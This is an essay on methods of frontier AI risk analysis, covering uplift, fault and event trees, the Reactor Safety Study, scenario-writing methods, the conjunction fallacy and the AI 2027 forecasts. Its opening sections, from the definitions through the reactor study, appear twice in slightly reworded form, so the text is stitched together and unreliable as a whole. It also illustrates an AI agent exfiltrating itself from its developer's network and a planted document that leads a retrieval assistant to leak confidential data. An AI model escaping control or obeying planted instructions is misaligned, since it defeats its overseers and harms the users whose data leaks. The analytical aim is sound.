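# Combining Qualitative and Quantitative Reasoning in Frontier AI Risk Analysis

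## What a risk analysis of frontier AI must supply

Frontier AI risk analysis studies how the most capable general-purpose AI systems could contribute to large-scale harm, how likely that harm is, and how much damage it would do. These systems are mostly large language models and the software agents that run on them, which can write code, explain laboratory procedures and operate a computer with little supervision. Analysts worry chiefly about cyber attacks, biological weapons made with a model's help, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

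No catastrophe of these kinds has happened yet, so analysts have no past cases to count. They work instead from qualitative and quantitative evidence, and most of the difficulty lies in combining the two. Qualitative evidence is descriptive and includes scenario narratives, causal arguments and expert reasoning. Test results, incident counts, simulation outputs and experts' probability estimates are all quantitative evidence.

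### Three questions

The standard account of risk comes from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 broke it into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies this account to AI. A scenario answers the first question by describing a sequence of events that leads from an AI capability or failure to a specific harm. Writing one is mostly qualitative work. Estimating likelihood requires numbers, which come from past counts where they exist and otherwise from tests or expert judgment. Estimating the size of the harm requires loss records or casualty models, but the scenario must first specify who is harmed.

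The evidence only loosely matches the question. A failure rate is a number, but using it requires a judgment about causes to decide whether the equipment it came from resembles the equipment being analyzed.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two definitions of risk. In ISO 31000, a general management standard, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives and can include gains. In the safety guide ISO/IEC 51, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety analysts use the second definition.

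Bicycle theft in a town can illustrate the remaining terms, using invented figures. The hazard is the source of the risk, in this case thieves with cutting tools. If they make 200 attempts a year and succeed in half, the frequency is 100 thefts a year. The severity is $500 a bicycle, so the risk is $50,000 a year. Then shops start selling cheap battery-powered grinders. Attempts rise to 300 a year and the success rate rises to 80 percent, which makes 240 thefts and a risk of $120,000 a year. The original $50,000 is the baseline risk, and the additional $70,000 is the uplift. In AI risk analysis, the new tool is an AI system. Baseline risk is the estimated risk when attackers make negligible or no use of AI, and uplift is the increase in attackers' success, speed, number or damage that AI assistance causes.

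More attempts alone would have added $25,000 and better tools alone $30,000. The other $15,000 comes from the two multiplying, so an analyst who studies each component separately and adds up the results will underestimate the increase. A single yearly figure also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones, and that distinction is most of what matters for catastrophes. An expected loss of $50,000 a year could come from a hundred stolen bicycles or from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million fire.

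A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that an AI system completes, describes the system rather than the harm that results from its use. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model (a set of linked quantities used to estimate the likelihood and size of a harm) and object to reading them as its output. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect the baseline of attacks carried out without AI to become harder to observe, because as AI use becomes routine among criminals, investigators will be able to confidently classify fewer attacks as unassisted.

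### Known odds, judged odds and unlisted events

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated cases where calculation or a long record gives the odds, such as the toss of a symmetrical coin, from cases where neither does. He reserved the word "uncertainty" for the second kind, which economists still call Knightian uncertainty. In these cases, an analyst can describe the event clearly but has no measured odds for it.

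People can still judge such odds, sometimes well. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the example of horse racing, where the closing odds are only the opinions of handicappers and bettors, yet match the results closely over many races. But bettors see thousands of races and lose money when they are wrong. Experts have no series of AI-assisted epidemics to learn from, so there is little in the record to show whether an expert's 2 percent estimate for such an event is a good judgment.

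The race card also names every runner, but risk analysts have no complete list of possible harmful events. Unlisted events are those that no analyst has yet described or assigned a probability. For example, the bicycle estimate above leaves out a gang unbolting the whole rack and driving off with it. More data on cut locks would not fill that gap, because analysts cannot estimate the probability of an event nobody has thought of.

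General-purpose AI makes this problem acute. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers in nuclear and aerospace work can specify and bound the ways a system fails. But the same language model may help one user with a tax return and another with malware, its capabilities change with each new version, and the harm depends on what people around it do. Some events also go unlisted through neglect. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organizations do not systematically list even the misuse scenarios. Organized searches can find some unlisted events, but they cannot show that none remain.

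Many current AI risk estimates therefore amount to lower bounds, as participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper pointed out. These estimates cover only a few scenarios, which is good enough for identifying the dominant pathways or comparing two safeguards, but provides poor support for a claim that a system is safe. They are reliable lower bounds only if the figures for the included scenarios are sound, since one inflated figure can outweigh the omission of several scenarios.

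### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree is one of two standard ways safety engineers turn a scenario into something they can calculate. The analyst writes the harm at the top, asks what would have to happen for it to occur, and then asks the same of each answer. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur, or with an OR gate if any one is enough.

Suppose the harm is that a hospital permanently loses its patient records. That takes an intruder who encrypts the records AND backups that fail. The intruder gets in through a stolen password OR an unpatched server. Give the stolen password a 10 percent chance per year, the server 5 percent, and the backups a 20 percent chance of failing when the hospital needs them. If the causes are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate gives one minus the chance that none of them occurs:

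- chance that an intruder gets in = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145
- chance that the hospital loses its records = 0.145 × 0.20 = 0.029

That is about 3 percent a year, but the figure depends heavily on the assumption that backup failure is independent of the attack. A competent intruder looks for the backups and wipes them first. If this raises the chance of backup failure during an attack to 60 percent, the same tree gives 8.7 percent a year.

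An event tree runs forwards from a first event and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Suppose the hospital receives 40 phishing campaigns a year, in which fraudulent e-mails ask staff for passwords. One in four gets past the mail filter, which leaves 10. An employee gives up a password in one in ten of those, which leaves 1, and the second login check then fails one time in ten. That makes 0.1 break-ins a year, or roughly the 10 percent assumed in the fault tree. At the last branch, the backups either work (80 percent, with a loss of $200,000) or fail (20 percent, with a loss of $5 million). The expected loss is 0.08 × $200,000 + 0.02 × $5,000,000, or $116,000 a year. If AI-written messages fool employees twice as often, the expected loss doubles, an uplift of $116,000 a year.

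Analysts usually combine event trees and fault trees, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree at each branching point to estimate how often that safeguard fails. Lewis and colleagues did not dispute the logic, but they observed that real events don't always fit yes-or-no branches, since valves sometimes only leak and a fire may be trivial or enormous.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reception

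In 1957 American officials had an upper bound on the damage a large reactor accident could do, but no estimate of its probability, because they thought the probability impossible to estimate. Fifteen years later the Atomic Energy Commission had Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, direct a study to estimate both the damage and the probability. The study took about 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Jackson and colleagues count it as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

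No commercial reactor of the kind under study had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years of operation, so the team had to calculate the chance of a core melt from the chances of smaller failures. They drew event trees for thousands of accident paths and estimated each safety system's chance of failure from data on pumps, pipes, valves and human error. They then calculated health effects for 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and found that most melts would kill nobody. They put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in 100 million per plant per year, and the uncertainty on such probabilities at a factor of five either way. They noted that with 100 plants running, such an accident was about as likely as a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American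 city.

Rasmussen's team also had an argument that their list was long enough, though they conceded that they could not prove it was complete. They knew where all the significant radioactive material in a plant was, and they understood the physics by which fuel melts. Because a large release could happen only if fuel melted, they could work backwards from melting to its possible causes. General-purpose AI has no known event that every serious accident must involve, so I don't expect their argument to transfer.

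## What a risk analysis of frontier AI must supply

Frontier AI risk analysis is the study of how the most capable general-purpose AI systems could contribute to large-scale harm, how likely that harm is, and how much damage it would do. These systems are mostly large language models and the software agents that run on them, which can write code, explain laboratory procedures and operate a computer with little supervision. Analysts worry mainly about cyber attacks, biological weapons made with a model's help, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

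No catastrophe of these kinds has happened yet, so analysts have no past cases to count. They work from two other kinds of evidence, and most of the difficulty lies in combining them. Qualitative evidence is descriptive and includes scenario narratives, causal arguments and expert reasoning. Quantitative evidence is numerical and includes test results, incident counts, simulation outputs and experts' probability estimates.

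### Three questions

The standard account of risk comes from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 broke it into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies these questions to AI. The answer to the first is a scenario, a sequence of events leading from an AI capability or failure to a specific harm. Writing one is mostly qualitative work. Estimating likelihood requires numbers, which come from past counts where they exist and otherwise from tests or expert judgment. Estimating the size of the harm requires loss records or casualty models, but the scenario must first specify who is harmed.

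Evidence matches the question only loosely. Even to use a numerical failure rate, an analyst has to make a judgment about causes to decide whether the equipment it came from resembles the equipment being analyzed.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two definitions of risk. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include gains. Safety analysts use the definition in the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

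An invented example of bicycle theft in a town illustrates the remaining terms. The hazard is the source of the risk, here thieves with cutting tools. They make 200 attempts a year and succeed in half, so the frequency is 100 thefts a year. The severity is $500 a bicycle, so the risk is $50,000 a year. Then shops start selling cheap battery-powered grinders. Attempts rise to 300 a year and the success rate rises to 80 percent, so there are 240 thefts a year and the risk is $120,000. The original $50,000 is the baseline risk, and the extra $70,000 is the uplift. In AI risk analysis, the new tool is an AI system. Baseline risk is the estimated risk when attackers make negligible or no use of AI, and uplift is the increase in their success, speed, number or damage that AI assistance causes.

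More attempts alone would have added $25,000 and better tools alone $30,000. The other $15,000 comes from the two multiplying, so an analyst who studies each component separately and adds up the results will underestimate the increase. A single yearly figure also does not show how losses are distributed, which is most of what matters for catastrophes. An expected loss of $50,000 a year could come from a hundred stolen bicycles or from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million fire.

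A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that an AI system completes, describes only the system. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model (a set of linked quantities that yields the likelihood and size of a harm) and object to reading them as its output. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect the baseline of attacks carried out without AI to become harder to observe. As AI use spreads in ordinary crime, investigators will be able to confidently count fewer attacks as unassisted.

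### Known odds, judged odds and unlisted events

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated cases where calculation or a long record gives the odds, such as the toss of a symmetrical coin, from cases where neither does. He kept the word "uncertainty" for the second kind, and economists still call it Knightian uncertainty. In these cases an analyst can describe the event but has no measured odds for it.

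People can still judge such odds, sometimes well. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, give the example of a horse race. The closing odds are only the opinions of handicappers and bettors, yet over many races they closely match the results. But bettors see thousands of races and lose money when they are wrong. Experts have no series of AI-assisted epidemics to learn from, so if one of them puts the probability of such an event at 2 percent, there is little in the record to show whether that is a good judgment.

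The race card also names every runner, whereas risk analysts have no complete list of harmful events. Unlisted events are harmful events that no analyst has yet described or given a probability. For example, the bicycle estimate above leaves out the possibility that a gang unbolts the whole rack and drives off with it. More data on cut locks would not help with that gap, because nobody can estimate the probability of rack theft until someone thinks of it.

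This problem is acute for general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers in nuclear and aerospace work can specify and bound the ways a system fails. A language model, by contrast, may help one user with a tax return and another with malware, its capabilities change with each new version, and the harm depends on what people around it do. Some of the gap is due to neglect. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organizations do not systematically list even the misuse scenarios. Organized searches can find some of the unlisted events, though no search can show that none remain.

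At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants concluded that many current AI risk estimates amount to lower bounds because they cover only a few scenarios. Such estimates are good enough for spotting the dominant pathways or comparing two safeguards, but they are poor support for a claim that a system is safe. They can be treated as lower bounds only if the figures for the listed scenarios are sound, since one overestimated scenario can outweigh several missing ones.

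### Fault trees and event trees

Safety engineers have two standard ways of putting a scenario into a form they can calculate. One is the fault tree, which works backwards from the harm. The analyst writes the harm at the top, asks what could cause it, and then asks the same of each cause. Junctions called gates join the causes. An AND gate means that all of them must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.

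Suppose the harm is that a hospital permanently loses its patient records. That takes an intruder who encrypts the records AND backups that fail. The intruder gets in through a stolen password OR an unpatched server. Give the stolen password a 10 percent chance per year, the server 5 percent, and the backups a 20 percent chance of failing when the hospital needs them. If the causes are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate gives one minus the chance that none of them occurs:

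- chance that an intruder gets in = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145
- chance that the hospital loses its records = 0.145 × 0.20 = 0.029

That is about 3 percent a year, and it depends heavily on the independence assumption. A competent intruder looks for the backups and wipes them first. If this raises the chance of backup failure during an attack to 60 percent, the same tree gives 8.7 percent.

An event tree runs forwards from a first event and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Suppose the hospital receives 40 phishing campaigns a year, in which fraudulent e-mails ask staff for passwords. The mail filter misses one in four, which leaves 10. An employee gives up a password in one in ten of those, which leaves 1, and the second login check fails one time in ten. That makes 0.1 break-ins a year, or roughly the 10 percent assumed in the fault tree. After a break-in, the backups either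 work (80 percent, with a loss of $200,000) or fail (20 percent, with a loss of $5 million). The expected loss is 0.08 × $200,000 + 0.02 × $5,000,000, or $116,000 a year. If AI-written messages fool employees twice as often, the expected loss doubles, so the uplift is another $116,000 a year.

Analysts usually use an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree at each branching point to estimate how often that safeguard fails. Lewis and colleagues accepted this logic but observed that yes-or-no branches oversimplify, because valves sometimes just leak and a fire may be trivial or serious.

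### The Reactor Safety Study and its reception

In 1957 American officials had an upper bound on the damage a large reactor accident could do, but no estimate of its probability, because they thought the probability impossible to estimate. Fifteen years later the Atomic Energy Commission had Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, direct a study to estimate both. The study took about 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Jackson and colleagues consider it the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

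No commercial reactor of the kind under study had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years of operation, so the team had to calculate the chance of a melt from the chances of smaller failures. They drew event trees for thousands of accident paths and estimated each safety system's chance of failure from data on pumps, pipes, valves and human error. They then calculated health effects for 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population. The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and found that the most likely melt would kill nobody. They put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in 100 million per plant per year, and the uncertainty on such probabilities at a factor of five either way. They noted that with 100 plants running, such an accident was about as likely as a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American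 population center.

Rasmussen's team also had an argument that their list was long enough, though they conceded that they could not prove it was complete. They knew where all the significant radioactive material in a plant was, and they understood the physics by which fuel melts. Because a large release could happen only if fuel melted, they could work backwards from melting to its possible causes. General-purpose AI has no known equivalent of fuel melting, a single event that every serious accident must involve, so this argument does not carry over.

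Critics in Congress distrusted the study, especially its Executive Summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included both past critics and past defenders of the study. The group judged the method sound. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands were too narrow. They blamed thin data, bad statistics and a weak treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once (the intruder who wipes the backups is an example). They called completeness in the mathematical sense "conceptually impossible" and said analysts should try to show that whatever they omit is small. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the group's findings with reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, the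 utilities' research body. It put the study's mean too high by a factor of 12, and agreed with the Lewis group that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13.

The NRC withdrew its support for only parts of the study. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the Executive Summary and said they no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. They still let staff use the estimates to compare designs, as long as staff kept the criticisms in mind, and they supported wider use of the method. In reply to a letter that month, the NRC denied having withdrawn support for the study.

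Ten weeks after the policy statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A routine disturbance shut the reactor down, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had named such disturbances, small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect that finding.

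The study's scenarios, then, held up better than its totals. American plants had run for several hundred reactor-years by 1979. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in 400 reactor-years, for example, is 2 percent. At the top of the study's error band, it is about 10 percent. One accident cannot establish the rate, but this one fits Lewis's wide bands better than Rasmussen's narrow ones. The study also seems to have given fires too little weight. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports that the NRC later ranked a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama as the second most dangerous plant event of 1969 to 1979, after Three Mile Island. The NRC kept the method, issuing a draft successor study in 1987 and revising it substantially after outside review.

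### Scenario work and estimation in separate hands

AI risk analysts have inherited these tools but, by their own account, seldom use them together. Touzet and colleagues find that researchers often build scenarios and estimate risks "in separate streams". They cite scenario research that uses fault trees to map routes to an AI catastrophe but assigns no probabilities to them. Many estimation efforts only measure what a model can do on benchmarks. Nine months later, Jackson and colleagues likewise wrote that scenarios and estimates are "often decoupled". Their paper is only partly independent confirmation, because Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote both papers, and SaferAI researchers develop the combined models that the papers favor. Both papers name exceptions, including recent cyber risk models that attach estimates to each step of an attack.

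Without scenarios, estimators measure whatever is easy to measure. They may know precisely how often a model solves a hacking exercise without knowing which step of a real attack the exercise represents. They also miss dependencies between events. In the hospital example, the estimated probability of loss tripled once someone considered an intruder who attacks the backups first. Nobody would have thought of this from separate data on intrusions and backup failures, however much they collected.

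Scenario writers without estimates can describe two plausible attacks on a hospital, one through the mail filter and one through the unpatched server, but they can't advise the hospital on which to fix if it can afford only one. Nor can they tell a regulator where to set a limit on tolerable risk, or a developer whether a safeguard has reduced the danger enough to release a model. EU and Californian rules now call for this last kind of assessment.

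## Scenario narratives: how they are written and where they mislead

Analysts need a scenario before they can make an estimate, so how they find scenarios limits what they can estimate. Some work mechanically, from lists or causal chains. Others have people act out a crisis, or they write a long story about the next few years and see where it leads.

### Ways of producing a scenario

The most mechanical method of writing scenarios is to combine lists. For misuse, an analyst lists who might attack, what they might attack, and how. Four actors (a lone amateur, a criminal gang, a terrorist group and a state), five targets and six methods give 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 combinations. The analyst strikes out those that make no sense or repeat each other, which leaves a set of one-line scenarios, such as a gang using cloned voices to talk its way into a hospital's network. Someone still has to fill in the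 steps. Existing catalogs can supply the lists. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) suggests going through MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' techniques, and asking what AI would change about each one. Phishing, for example, becomes fraudulent mail that an AI system tailors to each recipient. Combining lists turns up dull but workable attacks that nobody would have thought to write a story about, though it misses any that depend on an actor or method not on the lists.

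The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research and development. The questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The Centre discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into roughly ten scenarios. A rule against one pair of answers removes a quarter of the 512, so a handful of rules can remove most of the combinations, and any of those rules may contain an unnoticed assumption. One rule, for cases without an international treaty, excludes worlds in which one developer is a year ahead of all others while America's lead over China is under a year. But on the Centre's definitions, read literally, both would be true if the leading developer were Chinese, so what looks like a consistency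 check also excludes that possibility.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the nuclear industry's methods to general-purpose AI, starting from the AI system itself. They prefer breadth to depth because, they argue, a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their taxonomy sorts the possible sources of harm into the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its "affordances", meaning the connections and surroundings that let it act, such as Internet access. A fourth category covers the parts of society or nature that could be harmed.

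Assessors go through the taxonomy one entry at a time. In what the framework calls bottleneck analysis, they hold everything else fixed, suppose that one entry reaches the highest level plausible for this system, and ask what harm becomes possible. They also ask what would happen if the system did something harmful very well or something useful badly. The worst cases may mix the two, as when a system plans expertly but doesn't notice the side effects of its plan. Then they look at combinations, since skill in reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network might each be harmless alone but dangerous together. With 20 entries there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to take the larger combinations from known or suspected threats instead of going through them all.

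From there the assessors trace causes in both directions. They trace forward from something the system can do, and can use an event tree for this. One of the paper's examples is an AI assistant that answers questions from a collection of documents and can add outside documents to it. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant adds it to the collection, retrieves it weeks later while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to a stranger. The assessors also trace backward from a harm, such as this leak, to what could have caused it, and can use a fault tree for this. Tracing backward keeps the search tied to harms people care about and shows which routes the forward search missed.

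The result is a written scenario with an initiating event, intermediate steps and a harm, plus a log of the evidence and assumptions behind it. Assessors also place each scenario in one of six severity bands and in a likelihood band, because they have no basis for exact probabilities. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and then take the highest reasonable estimate, so the bands are cautious estimates rather than best guesses. The spreadsheet that implements the method was still an early test version when the paper appeared, so the method had little or no track record.

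In a war game, people take the roles of governments, companies or attackers, and sometimes of the AI system. An organizer sets the opening situation and decides the result of each move. The game produces a record of what people with conflicting aims did to one another, which is hard for one writer to invent. The economist Thomas Schelling argued for games because nobody, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to him. A plan to disconnect a hospital's network may look sound until the player who runs the ambulances asks where to take the patients. But each game follows only one path, and players who lose nothing by escalating may escalate more readily than a minister would. If three games in ten end in war, it doesn't follow that the chance of war is 30 percent, because the result depends on those players and that opening situation.

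The last method is the single long narrative. The writer starts from the present and works out what would happen next, one period at a time, until the story ends. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, did this in 2021 in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, by then Kokotajlo's co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. People remember the 2021 story because it proved accurate. Nobody has kept count of the long AI narratives that proved wrong, so one success is weak evidence for the method.

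### What a narrative supplies

Narratives are useful first for finding events that the analysis has not yet listed. Writing out the steps also shows how the harm would come about. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that makes a new DNA sequence from AI-written specifications without a safety review. A table of probabilities could include that step within a single line, such as "attacker obtains pathogen, 5 percent". In a narrative, someone has to order the DNA and someone has to make it, so it becomes obvious that the maker could check the order first.

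Knowing the mechanism also helps an analyst see when a number no longer applies. Suppose DNA suppliers catch nine in ten dangerous orders. That figure is useful as long as attackers buy from suppliers. Once attackers can make the DNA on their own machine, the figure is still correct but no longer bears on the attack, and an analyst who has only the figure would have no reason to notice.

### Why detail persuades

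In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

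In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion with the suspension, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe. No forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. Readers of a scenario narrative also see only one version, the detailed one.

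The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Suppose, in an invented story about loss of control, that there is a 4 percent chance this year that an AI agent copies itself out of its developer's network.

| The story so far | Share of remaining cases | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself out of the network | | 4% |
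| ...using an engineer's stolen password | 1 in 4 | 1% |
| ...on a holiday weekend, with few security staff at work | 1 in 5 | 0.2% |
| ...and then rents servers with stolen card details | 1 in 2 | 0.1% |

Each added line explains something a doubtful reader would question, such as how the AI got out, why nobody noticed, or how it paid for somewhere to run. Together, these lines make the story more convincing but 40 times less likely. Long narratives have the same problem even when every step is likely. If each of twenty developments has a 90 percent chance, given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is 12 percent.

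Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the whole risk because one detail is implausible. The 0.1 percent is the probability of this one version, while the 4 percent covers every way the agent could get out. A critic who shows that the holiday weekend is absurd has removed only 0.2 of the 4 percentage points.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the conjunction fallacy, at least in simple cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 percent did. Thinking in counts seems to remind people that the first group contains the second.

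Selection can also mislead readers, because writers develop the cases that hold attention. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors begin with the pathways that look most severe. The Centre for Future Generations left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Both choices make sense for deciding what to prepare for. Because of such choices, though, readers can't estimate how likely a bad outcome is by counting how many published scenarios end badly.

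Stories are also hard to refute. If an event hasn't happened, the writer can say that it still will, and if it happened differently, that the gist was right. Critics can also make claims that are hard to test. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that relays *The Guardian*, the psychologist Gary Marcus dismissed Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, as a work of fiction. That may be fair, but it doesn't identify a step that is wrong. In the same report, Malcolm Murray of SaferAI made a more useful objection, because observers can check both of its claims. He thought such a scenario would need AI systems with many more practical skills, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society.

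### Preparing without probabilities

Scenario planners reply that much of this criticism mistakes their purpose, which is to let an organization test its plans against several futures. They worry that if they gave probabilities, managers would be tempted to prepare for the most likely future and forget the others. The Centre for Future Generations likewise says its scenarios are not predictive. It took ideas from Shell's energy scenarios and from the socio-economic pathways of the UN's climate panel, both of which combine stories with detailed modeling. The figures in such work describe conditions within a scenario, such as energy use, so a planner can use them without saying how likely the scenario is. In a related proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo called in October 2025 for concrete stress tests of AI policy proposals.

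Touzet and colleagues disagree and argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs. Suppose a hospital group can spend $1 million on a separate backup network that would prevent a $50 million loss in one scenario. The network pays for itself on average only if the scenario has more than a 2 percent chance of happening while the network is in use. Managers who decide on that basis whether to buy it are in effect judging whether the chance is above 2 percent. Leaving the probability out of the report hides this judgment from anyone who might dispute it.

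The planners are right that measures that are cheap or help in nearly every scenario don't need a judgment of likelihood. Tested backups help against a gang, a state and a flooded server room, so the hospital can buy them without deciding which of the three is most likely. Measures that compete for the same money do need such a judgment, but a rough one is often enough, because the managers only need to know whether the likelihood is above or below 2 percent. Likelihood bands like those of Wisakanto and colleagues suit this kind of question.

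### AI 2027: a narrative with forecasts behind it

In *AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tried to provide both a story and numbers. In the story, an invented company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that take over its programming and then its research during 2027, until the systems far surpass human experts. In one ending, the race between companies and countries continues and the systems eventually kill everyone, while in the other, people slow down in time. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, in order, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They added the slowdown ending later because they wanted a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

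Five research supplements accompanied the story, covering computing power, the date of the first superhuman coder, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might acquire, and security against theft. The models in the first three could support statements about how much computing power OpenBrain has or how quickly its research accelerates. No model in the supplements could predict what a president or a company board would do, or which ending would follow. The authors relied on war games, expert comments and their own judgment for those parts.

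Even for automated programming, the story's date is earlier than the model's. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision, co-author Eli Lifland recalled that the original model had given December 2028 and that his own median had been 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines supplement, had expected the wait for superhuman coders to be about three times as long as the other forecasters expected.

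AI 2027 has its authors' modal year, the single most likely one, in its title, but their medians were somewhat later. An invented forecast shows how the two can differ. Suppose 2027 has a 20 percent chance, 2028 has 15 percent, 2029 has 12 percent, and the remaining 53 percent is spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the event will probably come after 2029. To prevent misunderstandings, the authors added a note about this to the website in November 2025, seven months after the story was published.

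In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. Part of that model extrapolated the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled humans' working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. Time horizons had been doubling at a fairly steady rate, but the forecasters gave substantial weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. titotal objected that they had little evidence for this curve and that it produces an early date almost regardless of the other inputs.

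Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and superhuman coding is ten doublings away. Superhuman coding then arrives in 50 months at a steady rate, or 33 on the faster curve. If today's AI systems are a thousand times worse than assumed, the goal is ten doublings further away. That adds another 50 months at a steady rate, but only 11 on the faster curve. The faster curve fits any number of doublings within 50 months because it becomes infinite at that point, so under this assumption, measurements of today's systems have little effect on the forecast.

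titotal also found that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not show their model's own curve. Lifland replied, conceding this and other errors, and the forecasters corrected the model while still treating the faster curve as a serious possibility. The graph mattered more than one might expect. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that time horizons had since grown at 0.66 times the speed on the mistaken graph, but at 1.04 times the speed of a suitable path from the actual model. So the same measurements put progress either a third slower than forecast or on schedule, depending on which curve the grader uses.

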